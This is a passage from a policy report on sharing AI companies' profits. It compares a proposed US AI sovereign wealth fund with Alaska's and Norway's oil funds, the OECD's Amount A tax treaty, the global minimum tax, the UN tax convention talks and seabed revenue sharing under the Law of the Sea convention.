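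A gift of 5% would therefore do little for someone who had lost a job to AI. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors called the idea a publicity stunt or a way to win favor with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. These motives don't make the shares worth less to the public, but they make it important to know what the companies would expect in return.

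Trump has shown interest but has not made a proposal. In June he said that a public stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalizing the leading labs but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 23 November he said he would have "loved" to own part of Nvidia but was worried about legal problems. Semafor has since reported that he is considering it anyway, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

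The administration hasn't announced a stake in any of the three. It took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 under an existing chip-subsidy law, but a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress, Axios reported. Officials also disagree about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put them in children's Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a public wealth fund. Income from the government's shares currently goes into the general budget, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct it to people harmed by AI.

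### How Alaska and Norway did it

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into the fund, which invests the money in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state can spend the earnings but not the original deposits. The fund is now worth $91 billion. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and this year's is $1,200, Schena writes. Five per cent of the fund would be around $6,000 for each resident, but most of the money the state draws goes into its budget rather than to dividends.

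Norway's government puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. The fund invests only outside Norway and holds at most 10% of any listed company. Under a budget guideline, the government can spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly what it expects the investments to earn after inflation.

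Sanders's fund would be three times the size of Norway's, but it would serve about sixty times as many people. It would hold around $20,000 for each American, compared with about $410,000 for each Norwegian and $120,000 for each Alaskan.

Oil also suits this kind of fund better than AI does. An oil state receives new money each year for as long as the oil flows, whichever company pumps it, and no company can move the oil field abroad. A one-time transfer of shares brings in only what the shares earn afterward. An opinion article in The Fulcrum makes this objection to Altman's plan and predicts that it will run out after ten years. A fund that spent no more than its returns could last much longer, but it would depend entirely on how well the original companies did.

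Alaska and Norway spread their oil money across thousands of investments, so they can still pay for public services if the oil price collapses. An AI fund would start with all its money in one industry. Owning half of every American developer would protect the fund if OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, but not if both had to cut their prices to compete with Chinese models. The fund would also gain if the American companies competed less with each other, even though their customers would pay more. The bill requires the commissioners to promote fair competition, but more competition would lower the value of the shares they manage.

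Oil revenue arrives as cash, but AI companies mostly reinvest their earnings. For dividends alone to cover the $350 billion payout, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, half of it to other shareholders. Nvidia's total profit is running at about $261 billion a year.

Without large dividends from the companies, the fund would have to sell shares to give the public money soon, and the bill's summary has no rule for such sales. Anthropic's listing in November set a record by selling about $94 billion of shares. The fund would need to sell nearly four times as much every year, which could push prices down. If it sold a twentieth of its holding each year, its 50% stake would shrink to 30% in ten years, below the half it needs to block decisions. Until the companies pay large dividends, the fund can therefore give the public either money soon or lasting control over the companies, but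 it would struggle to do both.

### Is it a tax or a seizure?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but the bill would not compensate shareholders.

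Sanders replies that the public already has a claim on the companies. AI companies trained their models on books, songs, photographs and conversations from millions of people, and *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* concludes that the wealth should benefit everyone. This is a reasonable moral argument for sharing the profits of companies that train models. It is weaker for companies that build data centers or robots, which would also lose half their shares.

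The legal reply is that the bill imposes a tax, and American courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking of property. But most taxes are paid in money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed a family of raisin producers compensation for a program that required them to hand over part of their crop. Shareholders would probably compare their shares to the raisins. They could also argue that this is a tax on owning property, which the Constitution may require Congress to divide among the states by population. It's hard to predict which side would win.

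An ordinary tax on profits would avoid most of this trouble. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, which is a little like owning 21% of the company without any votes. A higher rate for very profitable AI companies would bring in more without requiring them to hand over shares. Unlike a tax, shares would give the government a say in how the company behaves and something it can sell before there are profits to tax.

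Other critics say that the levy would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, The Center Square reported. The bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders were the same. But it wouldn't stop founders from starting new AI companies in other countries.

### Owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to help it grow. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, for example, is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

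The conflict of interest also affects what the government buys. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. A company in which the government owned no shares would have good reason to doubt that the competition was fair.

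Sanders wants the public to own shares partly so that it can slow AI down. The bill gives the voting rights to a commission that includes a safety expert, rather than to the president. This solves part of the problem, because a president couldn't simply order the commissioners to favor an ally's company, and the commissioners could vote against a release that managers wanted to rush.

But the commissioners would also have to consider the payout. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model and the fund's shares fell by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's next payment would drop by about $100. Voters who had come to rely on the money might oppose the delay and complain to their members of Congress.

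Norway largely avoids this conflict because its fund owns small stakes in foreign companies, which other governments regulate. The United States couldn't do the same, since nearly all the companies it would want shares in are American. It could give up its voting rights, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for shares promised under a Windfall Clause, but it would still have a financial interest in the companies.

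### Who bears the losses

Sanders argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The Treasury wouldn't have paid for the shares, so it couldn't lose money it had invested. The Intel deal is different because the government put in $8.9 billion. That stake was once worth as much as $61 billion but had fallen to about $41 billion by October, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government was still far ahead, but the fall shows that a single holding can quickly lose $20 billion in value.

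People could still lose income they had come to expect. If the fund's shares halved in value, the yearly payment would fall from $1,020 to $510, perhaps during a recession that the fall in AI stocks had helped cause. Basing the payout on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does to set how much it draws from its own fund, would make the drop more gradual. The bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would be more tempted to if every household had a stake in them.

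### Everyone outside the United States

The $350 billion payout would come to about $43 each if it were divided among all 8.2 billion people. If it went only to the poorest tenth, they would get around $430 each, a large sum for someone living on a few dollars a day. Under the bill they would get nothing, because all the money is for Americans, and the same is true of the versions that Bessent and Lutnick prefer.

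Limiting the fund's benefits to Americans fits badly with Sanders's argument. If AI companies owe the public a share because they trained their models on the collective knowledge of humanity, they owe it to Nigerian novelists and Brazilian photographers as well as to Americans.

The levy could make people abroad poorer. If foreigners owned a fifth of the companies, $1.4 trillion of the $7 trillion would come from them and go to Americans. The levy would also take half the stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, whose mission covers everyone, not only Americans.

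Congress could share the payout with other countries. Sending a tenth abroad would provide $35 billion a year and reduce each American's payment from $1,020 to about $920. Under the bill, the commissioners couldn't do this themselves, and a later Congress could repeal any law that shared the money. Unless the United States also signed a treaty, no other country would have a legal claim to it.

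## The attempt to share taxing rights over the largest companies

In July 2023, 138 governments backed a plan for a treaty that would have given countries around the world the right to tax part of the profits of America's largest companies. They negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that also runs tax talks for many other countries. The talks were about the digital economy in general rather than AI, but the treaty's main rule, Amount A, is the closest governments have come to acting together on the profits of a few giant firms.

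Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. A company in California can therefore sell subscriptions to millions of Brazilians and owe Brazil no tax on the profit. Amount A, part of "Pillar One" of a package that governments agreed in outline in October 2021, would let Brazil tax some of that profit. "Pillar Two", a global minimum tax, has progressed much further.

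### How the rule works

The OECD published the treaty text, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, in October 2023. The treaty covers corporate groups with yearly revenue above €20 billion and pre-tax profit above 10% of revenue. It makes exceptions for oil and mining, regulated finance, defence and businesses that operate mainly within one country.

The rule leaves profit of up to 10% of revenue alone and treats the rest as excess. The countries where the customers are may tax a quarter of the excess, each in proportion to its share of the group's sales. For a group with revenue of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion, the calculation is:

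- Profit up to 10% of revenue: 10% × €100 billion = €10 billion
- Excess profit: €30 billion − €10 billion = €20 billion
- Profit reassigned to customers' countries: 25% × €20 billion = €5 billion
- Profit that a country with 2% of the sales may tax: 2% × €5 billion = €100 million
- Tax the country collects at a rate of 25%: €25 million

The group only has to earn €1 million a year from customers in the country, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion, and it doesn't need an office there. Revenue from an online advertisement counts in the country where the viewer is, and revenue from most other online services counts where people use them.

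Other governments already have the right to tax that €5 billion, so some of them have to tax less of it. This obligation falls first on countries where the group reports very high profits compared with its spending on wages and equipment. These are often low-tax countries where a group keeps its patents but employs few people. A customer's country also gets less, or nothing, if it already taxes a lot of the group's excess profit under the old rules.

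Amount A therefore mostly moves tax from one treasury to another. It raises extra money only to the extent that the countries gaining the right to tax have higher rates than the countries losing it.

### What it would mean for AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have annual revenue well over €20 billion, but their operating losses would keep them outside the rule. It would also be slow to reach them if they became very profitable. A group that has been outside the rule for two years comes under it only if its margin was above 10% in at least two of the previous four years and is above 10% over five years as a whole. A lab coming out of a long run of losses would therefore face Amount A in its third profitable year at the earliest, and customers' countries would get nothing from the first two. The lab could also deduct some of its earlier losses.

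Nvidia is already profitable enough for the rule to apply. Four quarters like its latest would bring it about $463 billion in revenue and roughly $331 billion in pre-tax profit, of which the rule would reassign about $71 billion. But the United States might keep the right to tax much of that. Revenue from a component counts where the final customer receives the finished product, which for an AI chip usually means a data center. Most of the recently added computing capacity is in the United States, which already taxes Nvidia. A chatbot company's reassigned profit would be spread much more widely, because its revenue counts where its users are.

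The treaty's measure of profit excludes changes in the value of shares that a company owns, so a jump in the value of Google's stake in Anthropic would not increase the profit that countries could tax at Google. The 2020 Windfall Clause left open whether to count such changes.

In a windfall, the sums could be as large as those under the Windfall Clause. If a company made a profit of $1.5 trillion on revenue of $3 trillion, Amount A would reassign $300 billion of the profit, which would bring in $75 billion at a tax rate of 25%. The Clause's brackets would take about $56 billion from the same company in 2026. However, some of the $75 billion would go to the company's own host state for sales at home, and much of the rest would replace tax that the company already paid elsewhere.

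### Who would gain

The OECD (2023) estimated from 2021 figures that the rule would have covered 106 groups and reassigned $204.6 billion of their profit. Governments as a whole would have collected between $17.4 billion and $31.7 billion more tax, or at most about $4 for each person in the world.

The estimate had been $5 billion to $12 billion in 2020. It rose partly because of better data and changes to the rule, but also because the biggest companies had become much more profitable. A rule that yields more as profits grow is useful for sharing a windfall, since governments wouldn't have to renegotiate it. Large digital companies, including electronics makers, accounted for about half of the profit in an earlier estimate, according to International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*.

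About 70% of the reassigned taxing rights would come from investment hubs, which the OECD defines as places where the stock of foreign investment exceeds 150% of GDP. Low-income countries would gain the most relative to the corporate tax they collect now.

Poor countries collect very little now, and the formula would add little because it follows sales and poor people don't buy much. A country with 0.01% of the sales in the €100 billion example could tax €500,000 of profit and would collect €125,000. The OECD's negotiators added a provision for companies that can't trace some of their sales to the final customer. Such a company can set aside up to 5% of the reassigned profit for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, divided among them according to the size of their economies. In the example, that would be at most €250 million of profit, or €62.5 million of tax for all of them together.

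### Why the United States could block it alone

The treaty needs 30 countries to ratify it, and together they must hold at least 600 of about 1,000 points. A country's points reflect how many of the parent companies of covered groups are resident there.

| Country | Points |
|---|---|
| United States | 486 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 182 |
| France | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 49 |
| Japan | 47 |
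| Germany | 45 |
| Switzerland | 34 |
| Ten other countries together | 100 |
| Every other country | 0 |
| Total | 999 |

Without the United States, the rest of the world has 999 − 486 = 513 points, 87 short of the 600 needed. No other country could block the treaty alone. If China and Hong Kong stayed out, the others would still have 817 points. If the United States joined, blocking the treaty would take all six of the next-largest holders in the table, from China to Switzerland.

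The United States could also end the treaty after it took effect. Any country could give notice to leave after five years. The treaty would end for everyone if a departure reduced the total below 550 points, and an American departure would reduce it to 513.

The American government might not have been able to join even if it wanted to, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate and 34 senators can block it. Under the treaty's points system, their opposition could also keep Amount A from taking effect in other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil.

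A lower threshold would have given one country less power, but it would have solved less than it appears to. A host state that stays out has no obligation to give tax relief, so the company could pay tax on the same profit twice. The treaty prevents this by reducing what customers' countries may tax. If a non-member would have been responsible for 60% of the relief, the country in the example could tax €40 million of profit instead of €100 million. This reduction always applies for roughly the first two years, and after that only where the two countries have a tax treaty with each other. If the treaty had started without the United States, customers' countries could therefore have taxed much less of the profit of American companies, which are nearly half of the companies covered.

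### The American withdrawal

Consensus was close at one stage, with only one member objecting to the text, according to International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals*. That member's concern was Amount B, a related set of rules for pricing routine marketing and distribution.

President Trump ended American participation by memorandum on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US implementation of OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A*. The Biden administration had asked for public comments on the treaty in late 2023 but had not ratified it.

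The direct cost to the US Treasury would have been small. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation put it at a little over $1 billion, according to Bug's *Trump ponovno prijeti recipročnim carinama zemljama koje su uvele tzv. digitalni porez*. Most of the taxing rights would have come from investment hubs, and the United States, as a large market, would have gained some too. So lost revenue doesn't explain the US refusal very well. An objection to other countries taxing American companies at all explains it better, and a formula more generous to the United States would not have removed that objection. In an AI windfall, the cost to the Treasury could also be much higher if the companies reported their profits in the United States instead of in a low-tax country.

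### Taxing the sales instead

Some countries had introduced digital services taxes without waiting for a treaty. These are taxes on a company's revenue from particular online businesses in one country, whether or not the company makes a profit. The British one takes 2% of the revenue that large social media platforms, search engines and online marketplaces earn from British users. According to Bug, it raised £944 million in 2025–26, up 17% from the year before.

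For some companies, such a tax brings in more than Amount A would. In the €100 billion example, the country with 2% of the sales would raise €40 million from a 2% tax on its €2 billion share of revenue, compared with €25 million under Amount A. With a 25% profits tax, Amount A brings in more once the group's profit exceeds 42% of its revenue, and Nvidia's is about 71%. But if a government extended the revenue tax to AI services, it would bring in money now from loss-making labs. It could also push them further into loss or lead them to raise prices for local users.

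The OECD treaty would have abolished digital services taxes in eight countries, including Britain, France, India and Italy, and any member that introduced a new one would have lost its share of Amount A. American technology companies stood to gain from that part of the deal. The taxes remained in place when the treaty stalled. The British government still calls its tax temporary and promises to end it once there is a global agreement.

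The United States has responded with threats. In October 2025, when French legislators were considering raising their digital services tax from 3% to 15%, the US House committee that writes tax law warned of "aggressive retaliatory actions", according to Mondaq's *If Countries Dish Out More DSTs, Section 899 Could Be Back*. The legislators later scaled the proposed rate back to 6%. The Trump administration was also collecting written promises from trading partners such as Argentina and Ecuador, which had no such tax, not to introduce one. Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" in April 2026. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax, singling out European countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty over digital services taxes* (2026).

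Lacey (2026), in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, urges Britain to keep its digital tax, because large technology companies can otherwise use international structures to pay very little. But a government has to weigh less than £1 billion a year in revenue against possible damage to all its exports to the United States. The tariff threat is still credible, although the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February. The administration has been rebuilding them under another trade law that uses investigations and hearings, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Its latest investigations concern manufacturing, not digital taxes.

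### The minimum tax went ahead

The global minimum tax came out of the same negotiations and involved just as many governments. It aims to make every multinational group with revenue of €750 million or more pay at least 15% tax on its profits in each country where it operates. More than 60 countries had put it into law by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

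The minimum tax spread because a country that stays out can lose money to countries that join. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. It pays €9 million, €6 million less than the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect the €6 million with a top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The company pays the €6 million in any case, so the low-tax country gains little by refusing it. The top-up is smaller for a group with many employees or a lot of equipment in the country, because the rules exempt part of the profit connected with them. A large AI data center would qualify for some of this relief.

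Hungary blocked the European Union's adoption of the minimum tax on 17 June 2022, which it could do because EU tax laws need every member state's consent. Three weeks later the Biden administration, which then supported the tax, gave notice that it was ending a 1979 tax treaty with Hungary. Hungary dropped its veto that December, according to Világgazdaság's *Félpénz jött be az adóból, ami miatt Biden felmondta a magyar kettős* (2026). It's hard to tell how much the pressure mattered, and American officials had criticized the treaty since at least 2010. But the United States was able to penalize Hungary for its veto in a way that no country has been able to penalize the United States for one.

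The tax now raises money, though less than some governments expected. Hungary collected 52.4 billion forints for 2024, 54% of its forecast. Ireland, where many American companies report profits, expects €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). An estimate reported by RegFollower put the worldwide gain at $155 billion to $192 billion a year, at least several times what Amount A would have raised. About a third of the gain would come from companies moving less profit into low-tax countries.

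That estimate did not account for the exemption that American companies later won. In 2025, Congress considered a "revenge tax" on countries whose taxes it saw as discriminatory. The US Treasury had it dropped in June, after reaching an understanding that American companies would be exempt from key parts of the minimum tax. In January 2026, the 147 members of the OECD talks agreed on the details, set out in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026). The US Treasury welcomed the agreement as a defence of American companies against "extraterritorial overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*.

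The exemption covers the two backup rules, under which other countries collect the top-up when the low-tax country doesn't. It applies to groups with American parent companies, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two* (2026). The official reason is that the United States has its own minimum tax rules.

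Ireland can still collect its own top-up tax from an American company's Irish subsidiary, so the exemption leaves much of the system in place. But if a tax haven now waives the top-up for American groups, no other country can use the backup rules to collect it. A haven that mostly serves American companies therefore has less reason to keep the tax. Milin and Georges's *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* calls the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax, which seems right. The next test is whether countries apply the rules honestly. So far they have mostly assessed their own laws, and in September the OECD's members agreed on how to review each other's, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026).

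### A tax convention without the United States

Meanwhile, developing countries have taken the question of taxing rights to the United Nations, where they have most of the votes. In 2024, 125 countries voted for negotiations on a tax convention, according to HeadTopics' *Nairobi*. Nine voted against, including the United States, and 46 abstained, most of them European. The United States left the talks in February 2025.

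The negotiators are working on a general framework and two additional agreements, one on resolving tax disputes and the other on taxing services that companies sell across borders, including digital ones (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). They discussed full draft texts for the first time in August 2026 and are due to deliver final versions in 2027 (Shukla, 2026, *Global Tax Reform Talks At UN*). Their sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December.

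Tove Maria Ryding, who follows the talks for Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, finds it "refreshing" to negotiate without American domination. In *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, she argues that American companies will have to follow the rules of any country where they want to do business. She also accuses the Europeans of trying to empty the text of content.

Ryding is right about the companies, because India doesn't need American permission to tax what a chatbot earns from Indian customers, although an existing tax treaty may limit how it does so. But a UN convention can't oblige a country that hasn't joined it to give tax relief, so the company might be taxed twice, and it can't stop that country from raising tariffs. Developing countries want each state to have one vote, which would prevent any state from having the formal veto that the United States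 had over Amount A, but wouldn't remove the economic power behind that veto. Retaliation may be less likely if many countries adopt the same tax, because tariffs on a hundred countries would cost American importers far more than tariffs on Britain alone.

### Too many countries or one unwilling host

Amount A was certainly harder to negotiate because so many countries had to agree. According to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*, turning the outline into a text took two years, and the text ran to over 200 pages, with more than 600 pages of explanation. Brazil, Colombia and India used footnotes to object to particular clauses. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, one member's concern about Amount B could hold up everyone else. The negotiations might have failed for these reasons even with American support.

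After January 2025, the treaty could not have taken effect even if every government except the United States had ratified it. Reducing the talks from 138 governments to 20 would have made no difference unless the United States was one of them and was willing to sign.

The minimum tax is good evidence that many countries can coordinate their taxes on big companies, but weaker evidence that they can share the proceeds. Each government keeps the minimum tax it collects, and much of the money goes to countries that are already rich, such as Ireland. Amount A would have required some governments to give up tax revenue to others, so it might have been harder to agree on however many countries took part. The United States also got its way on the minimum tax, but unlike with Amount A, other countries could run a weaker version without US participation.

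A treaty to share AI profits would resemble Amount A in this respect, and the host states would matter even more. The United States had just under half of the points for large, profitable companies, but companies based there earn nearly all of the revenue of specialist model developers. Congress would vote on whether to let other countries tax those developers' profits. OECD members haven't given up on the original idea. In October 2026 they asked the organisation to draw up a plan for further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

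## Seabed revenue: states that agreed to share in advance

In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments promised to share money that nobody had made yet, whereas Amount A would have divided profits that companies were already earning. That makes the convention the nearest thing to a Windfall Clause between states. Nobody has received any money under either of its two promises. One covers minerals from the deep seabed, which no country owns, and the other covers oil, gas and minerals from the outer part of a country's own continental shelf.

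### Minerals that belong to everyone

Lumps of rock called polymetallic nodules lie on parts of the deep Pacific floor and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. According to Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spent over three hours in November 1967 urging the General Assembly to reserve the riches of the seabed for humanity, and for poor countries in particular. The Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea later made it binding on its members.

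The convention calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". It lies under about 54% of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). Articles 136 to 140, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, set the main rules. The Area and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind". No state or company may claim any part of it, and members may not recognize such a claim. Mining there must benefit humanity as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries, and the International Seabed Authority must share the proceeds fairly.

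The Authority decides who may explore or mine the Area and would also distribute the money. This gives it a stronger position than the distributor under a Windfall Clause, because a company needs the Authority's permission before it can earn anything from the Area.

The International Seabed Authority has signed exploration contracts with 22 contractors, according to Abdul Malik's *Navigating The Legal Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining* (2026). It has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 but has not finished them, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reported that the Authority's Council approved no mining when it met in March 2026. Without mining there are no royalties to share. So far members have only paid money in, to cover the Authority's running costs, which were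 $12.5 million in 2025, according to its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026).

### Easier terms for industrial countries

Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, before the convention had even come into force. They wanted every country to join, which in practice meant winning over the industrial countries whose companies had the money and technology to mine. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) kept the common heritage principle but changed much of the rest:

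- Members no longer had to pay for a mine run by the Enterprise, the Authority's own planned mining company.
- Developing countries would have to get mining technology on commercial terms.
- The original limits on seabed production, which protected countries with mines on land, no longer applied.
- Miners' payments to the Authority had to be in line with those for similar mines on land.
- A majority in any one of four groups of countries could block an important decision in the 36-member Council. Three of the groups, including the main consumers of the metals and the main investors in seabed mining, have only four members, so three countries are enough.

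The rule on payments matters most for sharing a windfall. Even if seabed mining became extremely profitable, the Authority would collect roughly what a government gets from an ordinary mine. It also couldn't change the terms of an existing contract unless the miner agreed.

Germany, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The agreement also offered a Council seat to the country with the largest economy, the United States, which has never ratified the convention.

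### What each country might get

Under the terms now in negotiation, a miner would pay 2.5% of the value of its production for the first five years and 7.5% after that, plus fixed fees. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2023 that one mine would bring the Authority $90 million to $105 million a year on average. The Authority would first have to cover its own costs and compensate developing countries whose mines on land lost business. With $100 million from one mine, the sum might look like this:

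- Running the Authority, at the budget its Finance Committee recommended for 2027–28: about $15 million
- Compensation, if it took a quarter of the revenue, an assumption that Cooper cites: $25 million
- Left to share: $60 million

That is less than a cent for each person in the world, or an average of $350,000 for each of the 171 members. Under the 2020 Windfall Clause brackets, a firm that earned 2% of gross world product would owe about 2,700 times the revenue from one such mine.

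A study commissioned by Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, found that the returns to states would be tiny even with six mines. Cooper, who wrote for the Authority, also expects the early payments to be too small to make much difference to most developing countries.

The Authority's Finance Committee began work on sharing rules in 2018 and has since compared three formulas. In 2023 it agreed that one of them was a useful starting point. In Cooper's figures for that formula, a country's share is proportional to its population divided by its income per head, so larger and poorer countries get more, subject to a minimum and a maximum. The table shows how the formula would divide $250 million, using average incomes for 2015 to 2019.

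| Country | Income per head | Yearly payment | For each resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $9,320 | $17.0 million | 1 cent |
| Bangladesh | $1,613 | $11.3 million | 7 cents |
| Egypt | $3,197 | $3.4 million | 4 cents |
| Brazil | $9,566 | $2.5 million | 1 cent |
| Bolivia | $3,316 | $386,000 | 3 cents |
| Barbados | $16,979 | $29,000 | 10 cents |

Barbados is the richest of these countries but gets the most per resident, apparently because it receives the minimum payment. China gets the largest sum despite being much richer than Bangladesh. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021), population affected the results far more than income did under every formula, so a few countries would gain exceptionally large shares. A similar formula for AI profits would send a lot of money to China, which is already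 one of the two main host states.

The Finance Committee also assumed that countries outside the convention should not get a share, because they would be free-riding on members that had paid the Authority's bills for decades. But this exclusion gives a rich country little reason to join, because the United States, for example, would get only about $600,000 of the $250 million under the same formula.

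In July 2026 the committee was still discussing whether to send money directly to governments or spend it through a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for work such as ocean research and training. The committee decides such questions by consensus, so any of its 15 members can hold up a recommendation. The Council and the Assembly, which includes all members, must then approve the rules.

### Oil from the outer shelf

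A coastal country controls the oil and minerals in its continental shelf out to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from shore, and farther where the shelf naturally extends beyond that. During the negotiations, countries with wide shelves wanted to keep the outer part. Others, many of them landlocked, wanted that seabed to belong to everyone. Under the compromise, the countries with wide shelves got the outer part but promised to share some of the revenue from it.

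Article 82 of the *United Nations convention on the law of the sea*, as reproduced by Sodir, sets the rates. A country pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral it produces is exempt.

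Suppose a field produces $2 billion of oil a year for 20 years. Because oil fields usually decline, the table also shows the results if output falls by 10% a year after the fifth year.

| Year | Rate | Payment with steady output | Payment with falling output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 | 1% | $20 million | $18 million |
| 9 | 4% | $80 million | $52 million |
| 12 | 7% | $140 million | $67 million |
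| 20 | 7% | $140 million | $29 million |
| All 20 years | | $1.68 billion | $680 million |

If output is steady, the country pays 4.2% of the value of all the oil. If output falls, it pays only 2.8%, because more of the oil is produced in the free years. A similar schedule for AI would exempt companies in the years when they most need money for computers, but it would also miss any windfall that came early and didn't last.

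Because the payment is based on the value of the oil, nobody has to agree on how to measure profit. But it can take a large share of the profit from a field with high costs. If costs were 90% of revenue, a payment of 7% of revenue would be 70% of the profit.

The first payments may come from Canada. Bay du Nord, a proposed oil project off Newfoundland, should be the first to trigger Article 82, according to Castanet's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees*. Even if production started in 2027, Canada would owe nothing until 2032. Provincial officials say the total could reach $1 billion.

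The federal government has agreed to pay this itself instead of charging Equinor and BP, the companies behind the project. Danielle LaBrash of the International Institute for Sustainable Development calls this a subsidy to an international oil company. The convention allows it because the country owes the money and each government can decide who bears the cost. Under a treaty on AI profits, taxpayers in the host state could likewise end up paying other countries while the AI company kept its whole profit.

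### Mining without the Authority

The United States never joined the convention but had generally treated it as a statement of customary law. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The government relies on a 1980 law that lets it license American citizens and companies. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026).

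In January 2026 NOAA, the US ocean agency, began allowing companies to apply for exploration and mining permits together. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). In September conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying one of the company's applications without publishing key documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a permit decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

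Two of the company's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, have exploration contracts with the Authority that cover parts of that area. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether these subsidiaries were breaking their contracts, and both have challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Cooper estimates that one of the company's sites could bring the Authority $240 million to $285 million a year at full production. A company that mined with only an American permit would have no contract requiring it to pay the Authority anything.

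Other countries could make American permits less valuable by refusing to recognize The Metals Company's ownership of the nodules, as the convention requires its members to do. The company is fighting to keep its subsidiaries' contracts with the Authority, so it evidently still values them. But Korea Zinc, a South Korean company that could refine its metals, invested $85.2 million in The Metals Company in 2025, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. South Korea is a member of the convention, so its government may have to decide whether to enforce the rule against one of its own companies.

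### Did it help to agree early?

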